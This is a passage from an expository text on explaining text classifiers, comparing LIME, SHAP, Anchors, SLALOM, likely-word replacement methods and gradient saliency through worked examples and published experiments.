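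Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, brought several attribution methods together under the name SHAP. They consider all methods that give each feature one number and add the numbers up. Only Shapley values, they show, satisfy three conditions at once:

- **Local accuracy:** the scores and a starting value add up to the model's output for the full input.
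- **Missingness:** a feature that was absent from the original input scores zero. (This has nothing to do with missingness bias.)
- **Consistency:** if a model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before in every combination, its score does not fall.

The proof takes the removal operator as given, so each operator has its own set of scores that satisfies the three conditions.

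Running the model on every subset of the tokens is rarely practical, so Kernel SHAP estimates the values with the same kind of linear fit that LIME uses, and changes only the weights and the penalty. A text that keeps k of its n tokens gets the weight

π = (n − 1) / [ C(n, k) · k · (n − k) ]

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k tokens from n. The weight is infinite for the full text and for the text with nothing left, which forces the linear function to match the model exactly at both ends. LIME's weights don't do this, so its scores need not add up to anything in particular.

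Kernel SHAP also weights the altered texts differently from LIME. With 20 tokens, about 15 percent of the finite weight goes to texts that lose a single token, and another 15 percent to texts that keep only one. LIME gives a text reduced to one word a weight of only 0.008 if the 20 original words are all different. If the model behaves strangely on nearly empty inputs, this can affect SHAP values more than LIME's.

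In theory, SHAP does not need such inputs. Lundberg and Lee define f(S) as the model's average output over inputs that share the features in S. If S contains only the word "not" in the first position, f(S) is the average output over complete reviews that begin with "not". That average is hard to compute, so they treat the features as independent and replace each missing feature with its average value. Words have no average that is itself a word, so SHAP's text module, according to its documentation, inserts the tokenizer's mask token, or "…" if the tokenizer has none. It uses one altered text for each combination of features, without averaging. With a GPT-style model that has no mask token, removing "not" from "not bad" produces "… bad", which a reader could take for a hesitant but negative review. The scores are still Shapley values, but for a different function from the f(S) that Lundberg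 and Lee define.

### The running example, twice

The input to the invented classifier from the earlier sections has only two words to remove, so we can work out everything by hand. Masking requires one more output, which we set to 0.60 for "[MASK] [MASK]". The fits in this table weight all four texts equally, whereas standard LIME gives an empty text a weight of about 0.0003.

| Words kept | Output, rest deleted | Linear fit | Output, rest masked | Linear fit |
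|---|---|---|---|---|
| "not" and "bad" | 0.90 | 0.675 | 0.90 | 0.725 |
| "not" | 0.40 | 0.625 | 0.60 | 0.775 |
| "bad" | 0.10 | 0.325 | 0.20 | 0.375 |
| neither | 0.50 | 0.275 | 0.60 | 0.425 |

Start with deletion. Adding "not" to an empty text changes the output by −0.10, and adding it to "bad" changes the output by 0.80, so its Shapley value is 0.35. For "bad" the two effects are −0.40 and 0.50, and the value is 0.05. The linear fit has the same two coefficients, 0.35 and 0.05, with an intercept of 0.275. (The match is a feature of two-word texts. With three or more words, equal weights generally give different scores from Shapley values.)

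The fit misses all four outputs by 0.225. It even predicts a positive verdict for "not" alone, which the classifier calls negative. More samples wouldn't help, since these four texts are all there are. The trouble is the interaction between the words, which we can measure as

f(not bad) − f(not) − f(bad) + f(empty) = 0.90 − 0.40 − 0.10 + 0.50 = 0.90

An additive model cannot represent an interaction, so its best fit here spreads the 0.90 evenly over the four texts as error. Kernel SHAP has to be exact for the full and the empty text, so it is off by 0.45 on each of the other two. For "brilliant" and "wonderful", the same formula gives an interaction of −0.41. A negative interaction means that the words are partly redundant, and a positive one means that together they have an effect that neither has alone.

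LIME's software also returns R², the share of the variation in the outputs that the linear fit explains. Here R² is only 0.38, a poor fit that a heat map alone would not show. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged from the start that there may be no faithful linear explanation if the model is highly non-linear around the text, and they proposed showing users an estimate of the fit.

With masking, "not" keeps its 0.35, but "bad" falls to −0.05. Only the removal operator has changed, yet "bad" now opposes the positive verdict instead of supporting it. Adding "bad" to an otherwise empty text lowers the output by 0.40 under both operators. Adding it next to "not" raises the output by 0.50 under deletion but only 0.30 under masking. The sign therefore depends on how the classifier responds to "not" with a mask in place of "bad".

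Both scores are close to zero, so a heat map would colour "bad" faintly either way. The word does matter, but its score is small because two large effects nearly cancel, which also makes the sign easy to flip. Occlusion, which measures the word's effect only in the full text, gave "bad" positive scores of 0.50 and 0.30.

### What the scores amount to on simple models

If a model is simple enough to understand fully, we can check whether LIME explains it correctly. Mardaoui and Garreau did this mathematically. When the model only detects whether a certain word is present, LIME gives that word a score of 1 and every other word 0. For small decision trees that check whether a few words are present, LIME gives high scores to the words in the tree.

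They also studied linear models on TF-IDF vectors, which weight each word by how often it occurs in the text and how rare it is elsewhere. For these models, a word's LIME score is about 1.36 times its coefficient times its TF-IDF value. The factor isn't 1 because the software scales each vector to a fixed length, so deleting some words raises the values of the others.

Mardaoui and Garreau conclude that LIME gives meaningful explanations of simple models. That seems right, but none of these models uses word order, so the result is little evidence that LIME's explanations are meaningful for a transformer that has to process garbled text such as "As my kidney , isn' any can".

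They also found that a score can depend on the kernel width. In one review, the word "came" had a negative coefficient at a width of about 0.1 and a positive one above 0.2. They know of no principled way to choose the width, so this is a second setting that can change a sign. Their proof that the scores settle down as the number of samples grows is no help in practice either. The required number contains the factor exp(10/ν²), which is about 10⁶⁹ at the default width. (In their experiments, 5,000 samples agreed well with the theory.)

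Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2024), in *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability*, extended the analysis to a small attention model with one layer. LIME replaces removed words with [UNK] in their version. For a long text of distinct words and a single attention head, the score of the word at position t is approximately

score = 3/2 · w · (αₜvₜ − αₕvₕ)

Here αₜ is the attention weight on the word, vₜ is its value vector (what the word passes on when the model attends to it), and w is the final layer's weights. The second product is the same quantity for [UNK] at that position when every token in the text is [UNK].

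So LIME measures how much more the word contributes than [UNK] would. Suppose the word's own term, w·αₜvₜ, is 0.03. If the term for [UNK] is 0.01, the score is 0.03. If the [UNK] term is 0.05, the score is −0.03, even though the word's own term is the same. The score is zero when the two terms are equal, however much attention the word receives. Lopardo and colleagues say that this is reasonable but that the replacement needs to be chosen carefully. The formula is an approximation for one layer, and they warn that errors could build up in deeper models. Still, it shows that the sign flip in "not bad" doesn't depend on the numbers invented for that example.

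### Anchors

Anchors, a later method from the inventors of LIME, explains a prediction with a set of words from the text, called an anchor, that is enough to keep the prediction the same, rather than with linear scores. *Comparing Feature Importance and Rule Extraction for Interpretability on Text Data* (2022) defines the precision of a set A as the probability that the model makes the same prediction on an altered text that keeps all the words in A. The software estimates this precision by making many copies of the text, replacing some of the words outside A in each, and counting how often the prediction stays the same. It returns the shortest set that reaches a chosen precision.

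An anchor can express that "not" and "bad" belong together, but it still depends on the removal operator. Suppose we require a precision of 95 percent and remove each free word half of the time. With [MASK], "not" alone is an anchor, because the classifier classifies both "not bad" and "not [MASK]" as positive. With deletion, it classifies the remaining "not" as negative, so the precision of that anchor falls to 50 percent and the anchor has to contain both words.

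Anchors replaces words with the token UNK by default, but its package can instead use words proposed by BERT (*Understanding Post-hoc Explainers*, 2023). *A Sea of Words* (2022), a mathematical analysis of Anchors, compares the two methods on 50 restaurant reviews and a small neural network. Its theory of which words enter an anchor held about equally well with both, but BERT was 10 times slower and produced longer anchors. The anchors may be longer because a likely replacement often carries evidence of its own, as "disaster" does in place of "masterpiece", so more words have to stay fixed. The experiment doesn't settle this, and a small network may be less sensitive to UNK than a transformer.

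Anchors also replaces or keeps each copy of a repeated word separately, whereas LIME by default removes all copies together. *A Sea of Words* shows that a word disappears from the anchor once it occurs often enough. This is probably because some copies survive the replacement anyway, so none has to be held fixed. A review that uses "great" ten times could therefore get a high LIME score for "great" and an anchor without it.

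### Transformers average, and additive models add

The linear fit failed on "not bad" because of what the words mean. Leemann, Fastowski and colleagues (2024), in *Attention Mechanisms Don't Learn Additive Models*, argue that the transformer architecture itself works against such fits. They consider models that output the log odds of a class, log(p / (1 − p)), and ask whether a transformer can represent an additive model, in which

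log odds = b + w₁(t₁) + w₂(t₂) + … + wₙ(tₙ)

Here b is a constant and wᵢ(tᵢ) is the weight of token tᵢ at position i. Their proof for a single layer goes as follows:

1. Take a text that consists of one token repeated k times, such as "perfect perfect perfect".
2. All copies have the same embedding, so they have the same value vector v and the same raw attention score.
3. Softmax turns k equal scores into k equal weights of 1/k.
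4. The attention output is the weighted average of the value vectors, k · (1/k) · v = v, whatever k is.
5. The rest of the layer receives only v and the embedding of the token at which the classifier reads off its answer. Neither depends on k, so the output doesn't either.
6. An additive model adds the weight of "perfect" each time the word is repeated. Unless that weight is zero, the two models disagree.

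In a deeper network, every layer maps identical vectors to identical vectors, so the same argument applies. The only additive models such a transformer can represent are constant or depend on the first token alone.

The proof assumes that the model has no positional embeddings, the vectors that encode each token's position. With them, the copies of "perfect" are no longer identical. The proof also treats [CLS], the marker that BERT places at the start of every text, as an ordinary token. With this marker, a text never consists of one repeated token, and the marker's share of the attention shrinks as k grows. A real BERT can therefore detect the length from either the positional embeddings or [CLS].

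Leemann and colleagues reply that a network would have to undo the softmax for every possible sequence, and that there are far too many sequences for a network of realistic size. This argument is weaker than the proof, because the number of sequences alone doesn't make the task impossible. An ordinary linear model handles just as many with one weight per word.

The experiments therefore matter more than the theorem for real models. Leemann and colleagues generated texts from ten words with fixed weights, such as 1.5 for "perfect" and −1.5 for "worst", so that the true log odds were exactly additive. They trained BERT, DistilBERT (a smaller version of BERT) and GPT-2 on these texts, with positional embeddings. The transformers' outputs stayed almost constant as "perfect" was repeated more times, while simple fully connected networks learned to add. A four-layer BERT gave log odds of about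 2.5 for both "perfect" and "perfect perfect", −2.6 for "worst", −2.5 for "worst worst", and 0.0 for "worst perfect". An additive model that matches the first four values has to predict −2.6 for the last.

These test texts are themselves out-of-distribution. The training texts averaged 15 words, drawn independently, so a text of one or two words, or of "perfect" repeated many times, practically never occurred. A second test avoids this problem by using 10,000 new texts drawn in the same way as the training data. Leemann and colleagues fitted surrogate models to the transformers' outputs on these texts. For every architecture and depth they tried, the linear surrogate did worse than one built on averaging. Its squared error was 3.6 times as large for a one-layer BERT, but only 1.2 times as large for a one-layer GPT-2.

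### Two scores per token

The averaging surrogate is SLALOM, the softmax-linked additive log odds model. It gives each token a value v and an importance s, and predicts

log odds = Σ αᵢ v(tᵢ), with αᵢ = exp(s(tᵢ)) / Σⱼ exp(s(tⱼ))

The value is the log odds that the token would produce alone. The importance determines how much weight the token gets when others are present. In the BERT example, values of 2.5 for "perfect" and −2.6 for "worst" with equal importance predict −0.05 for "worst perfect", close to the observed 0.0. A word like "the" can have a positive value but an importance so low that any other word outweighs it.

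To test fidelity, Leemann and colleagues removed up to 10 random tokens from a text and compared each method's predicted change in output with the actual change. SLALOM's squared error was up to 70 percent lower than that of the next-best method, layer-wise relevance propagation, which traces the output back through the network. LIME and Kernel SHAP did no better than that method. The comparison somewhat favours SLALOM, because it uses two numbers per token and the version tested was fitted to texts with up to 5 tokens removed, while LIME and SHAP are fitted mostly to texts with far more removed.

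SLALOM's advantage disappears in tests that use only the ranking of the tokens. When Leemann and colleagues added tokens to an empty film review in order of their scores, SLALOM and SHAP tied at 0.032 and LIME scored 0.094 (lower is better). When they deleted tokens from restaurant reviews, SHAP did best, with 0.854 against 0.801 for the better version of SLALOM (higher is better). SLALOM therefore seems better at predicting how much the output will change, but no better at finding the tokens that matter most.

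SLALOM doesn't solve the problem of unfamiliar inputs either. Its faster version queries the model only with texts of two random tokens, which are even further from ordinary reviews than LIME's. SLALOM also can't represent negation, because it can only average token scores. In the running example under deletion, the log odds are −0.41 for "not" and −2.20 for "bad". Any weighted average of these is negative, but the log odds of "not bad" are +2.20. Leemann and colleagues acknowledge that SLALOM scores individual tokens and doesn't cover the meaning of phrases.

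### Does the theorem count against a fit around one sentence?

LIME needs a model to be roughly additive only on the texts made by deleting words from one sentence, not on all sequences. The proof compares "perfect" with "perfect perfect", but default LIME removes all copies of a word together, so these two texts never appear in the same fit. So, strictly speaking, the theorem doesn't rule out a good local explanation.

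But averaging does affect local fits, and the effect grows as more tokens are removed. In a text of 20 tokens with equal attention, where one token has a value of 2 and the rest have 0, the average is 0.100. Removing one neutral token raises it to 0.105, a change that an additive model can leave out with little error. Removing ten raises it to 0.200. Each neutral token adds nothing to the sum but lowers the average, by an amount that depends on how many other tokens remain.

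This suggests removing fewer tokens, which would also keep the texts more familiar to the model. But the samples would then rarely include a text with both words of a redundant pair missing. If we remove 2 tokens out of 20 at random, a given pair disappears once in 190 draws. If we remove 10, it disappears in almost a quarter of them. Large deletions make the inputs odd, but they also allow LIME and SHAP to give credit to "brilliant" and "wonderful".

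How much the failure of additivity matters also depends on how people read the scores. A Shapley value averages a token's effect over combinations of the other tokens, and this average is defined whether or not the model is additive. Leemann and colleagues object to a stronger reading, in which a score of 0.35 means that the output would fall by 0.35 without the token. Removing "not" from "not bad" lowers the probability by 0.80 under deletion and by 0.70 under masking, but the Shapley value of "not" is 0.35 in both cases.

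## Does filling the gap with likely words give better explanations?

Occlusion, LIME and SHAP all give the model texts with pieces missing, so their scores depend partly on how it handles incomplete text. One remedy is to fill the gap with plausible words. To remove "masterpiece" from "It's a masterpiece.", we can use a language model to find which words are likely there, run the classifier on "It's a classic.", "It's a disaster." and so on, and average the outputs. The classifier then mostly receives ordinary sentences. Two groups proposed this for text classifiers in 2020. Harbecke and Alt called their method OLM, and Kim, Yi and colleagues described theirs in *Interpretation of NLP models through input marginalization*.

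### Averaging over likely words

Both methods fill in the undefined term of the occlusion formula in the same way:

f(x without xᵢ) ≈ Σ p(w | rest of x) · f(x with w in place of xᵢ)

The sum runs over the words w in the vocabulary, and p is the probability the language model gives to w in that position. Both groups used BERT to compute p. OLM subtracts the average from f(x). Input marginalization converts both numbers to base-2 log odds before subtracting.

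Kim and colleagues illustrate the benefit with the review "It's also, clearly, great fun.", which their classifier rates as positive with a probability of 0.979. Replacing the second comma with [PAD] lowers this to 0.890, which makes the comma appear to matter. Replacing it with "a" gives 0.977. "Not" would lower the probability to 0.457, but BERT assigns "not" a likelihood of only 0.002 in that position, so it hardly affects the average over replacements.

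The averaging takes a lot of computation. BERT's vocabulary has 30,522 tokens, and Kim and colleagues saved time by skipping those with a likelihood below 0.00001. This left an average of 791 candidates per position and barely changed the scores. A 20-token review still needs about 16,000 runs of the classifier, compared with 20 for deletion. OLM draws 100 words per position instead, so the same review needs at most 2,000 runs.

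Harbecke and Alt showed that filling the gap with likely words gives different scores from deleting the word, but not that those scores are better. The correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.60 for entailment between pairs of sentences, 0.52 for film reviews, and only 0.25 for CoLA, where the task is to tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. The low figure for CoLA makes sense because deleting a word often makes a sentence ungrammatical, which that classifier should detect, while a language model's replacement tends to keep it grammatical. Harbecke and Alt didn't claim to have tested faithfulness, and wrote that no general evaluation of explanations existed.

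Kim and colleagues computed deletion curves for 700 film-review sentences, but replaced the tokens instead of deleting them and stopped at 20 percent. The area under the curve (lower is better) was 0.497 for input marginalization, 0.517 for occlusion with [UNK] and 0.528 for occlusion with [PAD]. The test favours input marginalization because both take their replacements from BERT. The test did not include plain deletion as a comparison method.

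They also compared the scores with sentiment labels that people had given to single words. Words labelled neutral got an average score of 0.053, against 0.175 with [PAD]. The lower score may not mean the explanations are better, because many neutral words, such as "of" and "the", are easy for BERT to predict, and the method gives such words low scores anyway.

### Predictable words score near zero

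Suppose we remove "bad" from the earlier example "not bad", and the language model gives "bad" a probability of 0.9 after "not" and "good" a probability of 0.1. The invented classifier returns 0.90 for "not bad" and, say, 0.10 for "not good". The average output is then 0.9 · 0.90 + 0.1 · 0.10 = 0.82, so "bad" scores 0.90 − 0.82 = 0.08, compared with 0.50 by deletion.

The reason is that the average includes the original word. If p is the probability that the language model gives to that word, we can rewrite the OLM score as

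score = (1 − p) · (f(x) − average output over the other words)

For "bad" this is 0.1 · 0.80. The classifier affects only the second factor. The first depends on the language model alone and limits the score to 1 − p, however heavily the classifier relies on the word. Using log odds reduces this effect, giving "bad" a score of 0.98, compared with 3.75 by deletion. Log-odds scores also have no fixed ceiling, so a fairly predictable word can still get a large score if the classifier is almost certain. But they too shrink to zero as p approaches 1.

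*Double Trouble* (Pham, Bui and colleagues, 2021) measured how often this happens. With one word missing, BERT's first guess was the original word 49 percent of the time in film-review sentences of about 20 tokens, and 65 percent of the time in reading-comprehension passages of about 299 tokens. When the guess was right, BERT gave it an average probability of 0.81 to 0.86. For example, BERT gave "hot" in "hot air balloons" a probability of 0.9997. Longer texts offer more clues to a missing word, so the problem probably gets worse with length.

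Leaving the original word out of the average would remove the first factor, and "bad" would score 0.80. Pham and colleagues reject this because the remaining words may be so unlikely that the text becomes odd again. That is a good objection for "hot", where all the alternatives together have a probability of 0.0003, but a much weaker one for "bad", because "not good" is a normal phrase.

The low scores are also defensible if, like Harbecke and Alt, we interpret a score as the value of the information that a word adds for the model. Anyone who has read "hot air" and knows that a word is missing can guess "balloons", so the word adds little. This is a coherent thing to measure, but somebody debugging a classifier usually wants to know whether it uses the word, and a score of 0.08 for "bad" is misleading about that.

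The scores also depend on which language model fills the gaps. When Kim and colleagues trained BERT further on film reviews, the score of "film" in one example fell from 0.256 to 0.007, and that of "movie" in another fell from 0.631 to 0.321, although the classifier had not changed. The extra training had made BERT assign these words a higher probability in reviews.

### The re-examination

Pham and colleagues compared input marginalization with plain deletion on three datasets, using classifiers built on BERT. They averaged over BERT's ten most likely words, which closely reproduced Kim and colleagues' main result. One of their tests was ROAR (remove and retrain), which they ran only on film reviews and also applied to LIME. In this test, lower accuracy after retraining indicates a better explanation. Accuracy was 92.62 percent with no words removed.

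| Source of the scores | 10% removed | 20% removed | 30% removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion, deletion | 74.59 | 68.94 | 67.89 |
| Occlusion, likely words | 76.22 | 70.07 | 66.54 |
| LIME, deletion | 75.51 | 75.30 | 77.45 |
| LIME, likely words | 73.99 | 72.22 | 70.82 |
| Random | 89.22 | 87.75 | 85.62 |

For occlusion, only the difference at 10 percent is statistically significant (p = 0.037), and it favours deletion. Pham and colleagues also ran a version of ROAR that replaces the words instead of deleting them, and found no significant difference. With six comparisons in all, chance alone would produce at least one significant difference about a quarter of the time if the comparisons were independent. So the experiment gives no sign that likely words help, though it doesn't show that deletion is better.

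Deletion also agreed better with the words that people had highlighted as important. On film reviews, its F1 score (where 1 is perfect agreement) was 0.53, against 0.52 for likely words. On the reading-comprehension passages, the scores were 0.23 and 0.09. This much larger gap fits the idea that words in long texts are easier to predict. As Jacovi and Goldberg argued, agreement with people doesn't test faithfulness, so these scores are weaker evidence than the ROAR results.

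A third test replaced the weights in the classifier's last layer with random ones, which should change an explanation of the classifier a lot. On film reviews, 71 percent of the deletion scores changed sign, compared with 62 percent of the scores from likely words. The scores of "hot", "air" and "balloons" stayed near zero through three randomisations, as the formula predicts. This is hard to defend if the score is supposed to describe the classifier.

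More natural texts did not help, partly because deleting one word has little effect on the classifiers. It lowered their accuracy by only 1.1 to 4.9 percentage points, whereas the texts that LIME generates lowered it by 16 to 26 points. Accuracy is a crude measure of this effect, since a probability can move without changing the predicted label, but the difference is large.

LIME did improve when BERT filled its many gaps. To save time, Pham and colleagues used only the most likely word for each gap. The improvement under ROAR was largest at 30 percent removal, where accuracy was 77.45 with the original LIME and 70.82 with BERT's words (lower is better). Agreement with human highlights got slightly worse. Deleting single words still did better under ROAR than the improved LIME at 20 and 30 percent removal, so someone who wants to rank the words in a short review may not need LIME or a language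 model.

### Resampling the neighbours

*Towards Hierarchical Importance Attribution* (Jin, Wei and colleagues, 2019) presents an earlier method, sampling and occlusion, in which the language model rewrites the words around the phrase under study, leaving the phrase itself unchanged. The method then replaces the phrase with padding in each of 20 rewritten texts and scores the phrase by the average change in output.

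This doesn't remove the odd inputs, because the model still reads padding in the middle of a sentence. It also scores a word by its typical effect rather than its effect in the review being explained. In rewritten reviews, "bad" would mostly appear in phrases like "very bad", so it would get a negative score even for a review in which it supports the positive verdict. Jin and colleagues intend this, because they want to find what a phrase contributes on its own before measuring what the combination "not bad" adds. They acknowledge that the method therefore comes closer to describing the model's general behaviour than to explaining one output.

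For BERT on film reviews, the method's word scores had a correlation of 0.63 with the weights of a linear model that ignores word order, compared with 0.22 for ordinary occlusion. That test favors methods that estimate context-free scores, as this one does. The comparison with human ratings of whole phrases is more informative, and there the correlation was 0.66 for the method and 0.41 for ordinary occlusion.

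### Replacement in text generators

All of these experiments explained classifiers. Zhao and Shan (2024), in *ReAGent*, brought replacement to models that generate text, where the output to explain is the next token. For example, a prompt mentions arriving in Tennessee, wanders off into an unrelated sentence and ends with "I was staying in my favorite city,". The model continues with "Nashville", and we want to know which tokens led to that. ReAGent works as follows:

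1. Give every token in the prompt a random score.
2. Pick 30 percent of the tokens at random and replace them with words that RoBERTa predicts.
3. Measure the drop Δ in the probability of the original next token.
4. Add log((1 + Δ) / (1 − Δ)) to the scores of the replaced tokens and subtract it from all the others. Then turn the scores into shares with softmax.
5. Replace the 70 percent of tokens with the lowest scores. If the original next token is still among the model's top three, stop. Otherwise go back to step 2.

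If the probability drops by 0.5, the replaced tokens gain 1.10 and the rest lose 1.10, so each replaced token's share grows ninefold relative to the others. If the probability rises, the replaced tokens lose and the rest gain. The final shares are all positive, so a token that made "Nashville" less likely looks the same as one that made no difference.

Zhao and Shan tested six models from the GPT and OPT families, the largest with 6.7 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. They used soft versions of comprehensiveness and sufficiency, which set some of the numbers in each embedding to zero depending on the token's score. They expressed the results as logarithms relative to random scores. On prompts like the one about Tennessee, ReAGent's comprehensiveness averaged 5.40, compared with 1.87 for integrated gradients, the best of its seven competitors. On biographies from Wikipedia,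 ReAGent scored only slightly higher than LIME, 1.98 to 1.91.

These figures don't show that the likely words are responsible. Zhao and Shan didn't compare ReAGent with plain occlusion. When they replaced tokens with random entries from the vocabulary instead, comprehensiveness was higher for all six models (9.43 instead of 7.49 for the largest, for example), and sufficiency was higher for four. It took thousands of rounds to meet the stopping condition with random words, but only 108 to 364 with RoBERTa's, so the extra rounds may explain part of the random words' advantage. The test also uses embeddings with missing numbers, which match no token. On this evidence, the main benefit of likely words in ReAGent is speed.

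### True to the model or true to the data?

The trouble with predictable words is a case of a wider dispute about Shapley values. The dispute is about how to average over the missing features, and there are two options:

- The **conditional** average draws the missing features from inputs that agree with the known ones. After "hot air", it would nearly always draw "balloons".
- The **interventional** average keeps the known features and draws the missing ones from the data without regard to them. After "hot air", it could draw any word.

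OLM uses the conditional average with a single token missing. SHAP's definition also uses the conditional average, but its shortcut of treating features as independent leads to the interventional one. In *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) argue that this shortcut is right and that attempts to improve on it are a mistake.

Their central example is a model with two inputs, each 0 or 1, that returns the first. In the data, the two inputs are always equal. Suppose both are 1. The average output is 0.5 when we know neither input. Under the conditional average, knowing only the second input raises this to 1, because the first must then be 1 as well. Knowing the second adds nothing once we know the first, so the second input's Shapley value is (0.5 + 0) / 2 = 0.25. The second input gets as much credit as the first, even though the model ignores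 it. The interventional average gives 0.5 to the first input and 0 to the second.

Conditional Shapley values give credit to an input that this model ignores. OLM fails in the opposite way, giving no credit to the first input, which is the only one the model uses. If we remove the first input, the second determines what replaces it, so the average output stays at 1 and the first input's score is 0.

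Janzing and colleagues support this with a causal argument. An explanation should describe what causes the program's output, and the causes are the numbers we feed into it. How those numbers are related in the outside world doesn't matter, since we can change one without changing the others. Their experiments with linear models also favour the interventional average, but they measure error against each coefficient times the feature's distance from its mean, which is what that average gives for a linear model. The causal argument is therefore stronger support than the experiments.

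Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, argue instead for the conditional average. Changing one number while keeping the others fixed can produce inputs that never occur, and a neural network may do anything on them. They generated data in which 20 measurements normally agree with each other, and trained a detector to find outliers, in which the first five contradict the rest. The detector made no mistakes. A correct explanation of an outlier should give the five highest scores to those five measurements. Interventional Shapley values failed to do this for a quarter of the outliers when there was little noise, and for two thirds when there was more. The conditional average failed far less often. The interventional method had mixed measurements from different cases, which created new outliers that the detector reacted to.

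Frye and colleagues also point out that conditional averages give the same explanation for any two models that agree on all real data. This would solve the problem of the two invented classifiers that differ only on the one-word review "not", which nobody writes. Interventional averages can differ between such models, and a developer can exploit this. Frye and colleagues trained a network to predict income from census data, then adjusted it to stop responding to the field for sex. Its predictions stayed the same for 98.5 percent of people, but the interventional score for sex fell to zero, while the conditional score barely changed.

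That zero is correct if an auditor wants to know whether the adjusted network uses the field for sex, because the network ignores it. But the network presumably gets the same information from other fields, so the zero is falsely reassuring if the auditor is concerned that decisions still vary with sex.

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, draw this conclusion in general. They call interventional scores true to the model and conditional scores true to the data, and give an example of each. Someone refused a loan wants to know what to change. In a model of loan defaults, resetting the features with the highest interventional scores to their average values lowered the predicted risk much more than following the conditional scores did. A biologist looking for the genes behind a drug response cares about the genes and not about one particular model.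 With 40 relevant genes hidden among 1,000, conditional scores found more of them, because the model had often picked one gene from a group of similar ones and ignored the others. (A model that spreads its weights over similar genes gave much the same benefit in seconds, while the conditional calculation took six hours.)

*Causal Shapley Values* (2020) offers a third option, which uses knowledge of how the features cause one another. The paper shows that when two features share a common cause, this option gives the same result as the interventional one. Text may fit this case, if we think of the writer's opinion as causing both "not" and "bad". The dispute is still open, and *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) describes the choice as controversial.

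Chen and colleagues think most explanations should be true to the model. That seems right for debugging a text classifier, but it is hard to do with words, because the interventional average would replace "bad" with words drawn at random according to their overall frequency and produce texts like "not the". Kim and colleagues tried such replacements and found the heat maps misleading, though they judged this by eye. The two averages agree when features are independent, so Chen and colleagues suggest rewriting a model's inputs as independent factors. That seems hard to do for a sentence, because grammar and meaning make its words depend on each other.

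## What does a gradient mean when tokens cannot change slightly?

Every method so far removes or replaces tokens, so somebody has to choose what the model gets instead. A gradient seems to avoid this choice, because the model runs only on the original text and we calculate how fast its output would change if the numbers in an embedding changed. But a slightly changed embedding normally belongs to no token, which makes it hard to conclude anything about a token from the gradient.

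### From a gradient to one score

The gradient g of the output f at a token has one derivative for each number in the token's embedding e. One backward pass, which applies the chain rule from the output back to the input, gives the gradients for all tokens. A heat map needs a single number per token, which can be computed from the gradient in several ways. Suppose that "bad" in the invented review "not bad" has the embedding (2, 1) and the gradient (0.3, −0.4).

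| Score | Calculation | Result | What it estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norm | √(0.3² + 0.4²) | 0.5 | the largest change in output per unit of movement, in any direction |
| Sum | 0.3 − 0.4 | −0.1 | the change in output per unit added to both numbers |
| Dot product with e | 0.3 · 2 − 0.4 · 1 | 0.2 | the drop in output if the embedding became zero |

So "bad" supports the positive verdict, opposes it, or gets a score with no sign, depending on the formula. The norm is the usual form of gradient saliency, and the dot product is called gradient times input.

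*Are Interpretations Fairly Evaluated?* (Liu, Meng et al., 2020) derives the gradient's norm and its dot product with the embedding from two definitions of importance. Under the first, a word is important if small changes to its embedding do a lot of damage. The most damaging small change runs directly against the gradient, which leads to the norm. Under the second, a word is important if erasing its embedding does a lot of damage, and the dot product is the first-order estimate of that damage. The paper compared six methods on small text classifiers, and each tended to do best on the test that matched its own definition. That makes it hard to call either score more faithful without saying which change we care about.

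The sum is the hardest to defend. If we rotate the whole embedding space and let the next layer undo the rotation, the model computes what it did before. The norm and the dot product stay the same, but the sum changes. Berman and colleagues object that changing an embedding tells us about the vector's components and not about the token. This objection applies fully to the sum and partly to the norm, because the most damaging nudge to "bad" points in the direction (−0.6, 0.8), and there may be no token in that direction.

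### The effect of a swap

We can answer the objection by using the gradient only to look from one token towards another. The estimated effect of replacing token t with token w is

f(text with w) − f(text with t) ≈ (e_w − e_t) · g

Suppose "boring" has the embedding (2.5, 1.5). Its difference from "bad" is (0.5, 0.5), and the dot product of that difference with the gradient is 0.15 − 0.20 = −0.05. The estimate for "not boring" is therefore 0.85, compared with 0.90 for "not bad". The estimated change compares two tokens and doesn't depend on how we choose the axes of the embedding space.

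*HotFlip* (2017) used this estimate to find single-character changes that fool a text classifier. It writes the estimate in terms of one-hot vectors, as the derivative for the new token's entry minus the derivative for the old token's entry. Each derivative equals that token's embedding dotted with g, so the two formulas are equivalent.

Gradients are attractive because they are fast. The survey *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021) explains that one backward pass replaces a separate run of the model for every possible token swap. With BERT's vocabulary of 30,522 tokens, a 20-token text has about 610,000 single-token swaps.

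Researchers still use the estimate. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) applies it to find the token replacements that would most harm a model trained on another model's output. *Unlocking Token Rewards via Training-Free Reward Attribution* (2026) applies it to reward models, which grade a language model's answers during training. It sets e_w to a neutral embedding and uses the result to score each token's share of the grade.

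Gradient times input is the same calculation with e_w set to a vector of zeros and the sign reversed. It estimates the effect of a swap with a vector that normally doesn't belong to any token, so the answer to Berman and colleagues works only if e_w belongs to a real token. Even then it answers only half of their objection, because we run the model only on the first token, "bad", and assume that the slope there stays the same all the way to "boring", across vectors that training never used.

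### How wrong is the estimate?

Replacing "bad" with "good", at (1, 3), gives an estimated change of (−1) · 0.3 + 2 · (−0.4) = −1.1. The sign is right, but a change of that size is impossible because it would take the probability from 0.90 to −0.20. The classifier gave "not good" 0.10 in the previous section, so the true change is −0.80.

Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)*, write down the error exactly. Let Δ be the difference between the two embeddings, and let H be the Hessian, the table of second derivatives, which describes how the gradient itself changes. Then

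error = ½ · |Δᵀ H Δ|

with H taken at some point between the embeddings. If the curvature is about the same everywhere, doubling the distance makes the error four times as large. With pixels we can keep the distance small, but the distance between two tokens is fixed.

A gradient can also be zero for an input that matters. Pramanik and colleagues give the example of a unit that outputs x₁ + x₂ − 2 if this is positive and 0 otherwise. At (0, 0) the output and both derivatives are 0, yet raising x₁ to 2.1 gives an output of 0.1. An input that matters can also have a small gradient when the predicted probability is close to 1. In "a brilliant, wonderful film", which scores 0.98, both adjectives would probably get small gradients, just as they got small occlusion scores.

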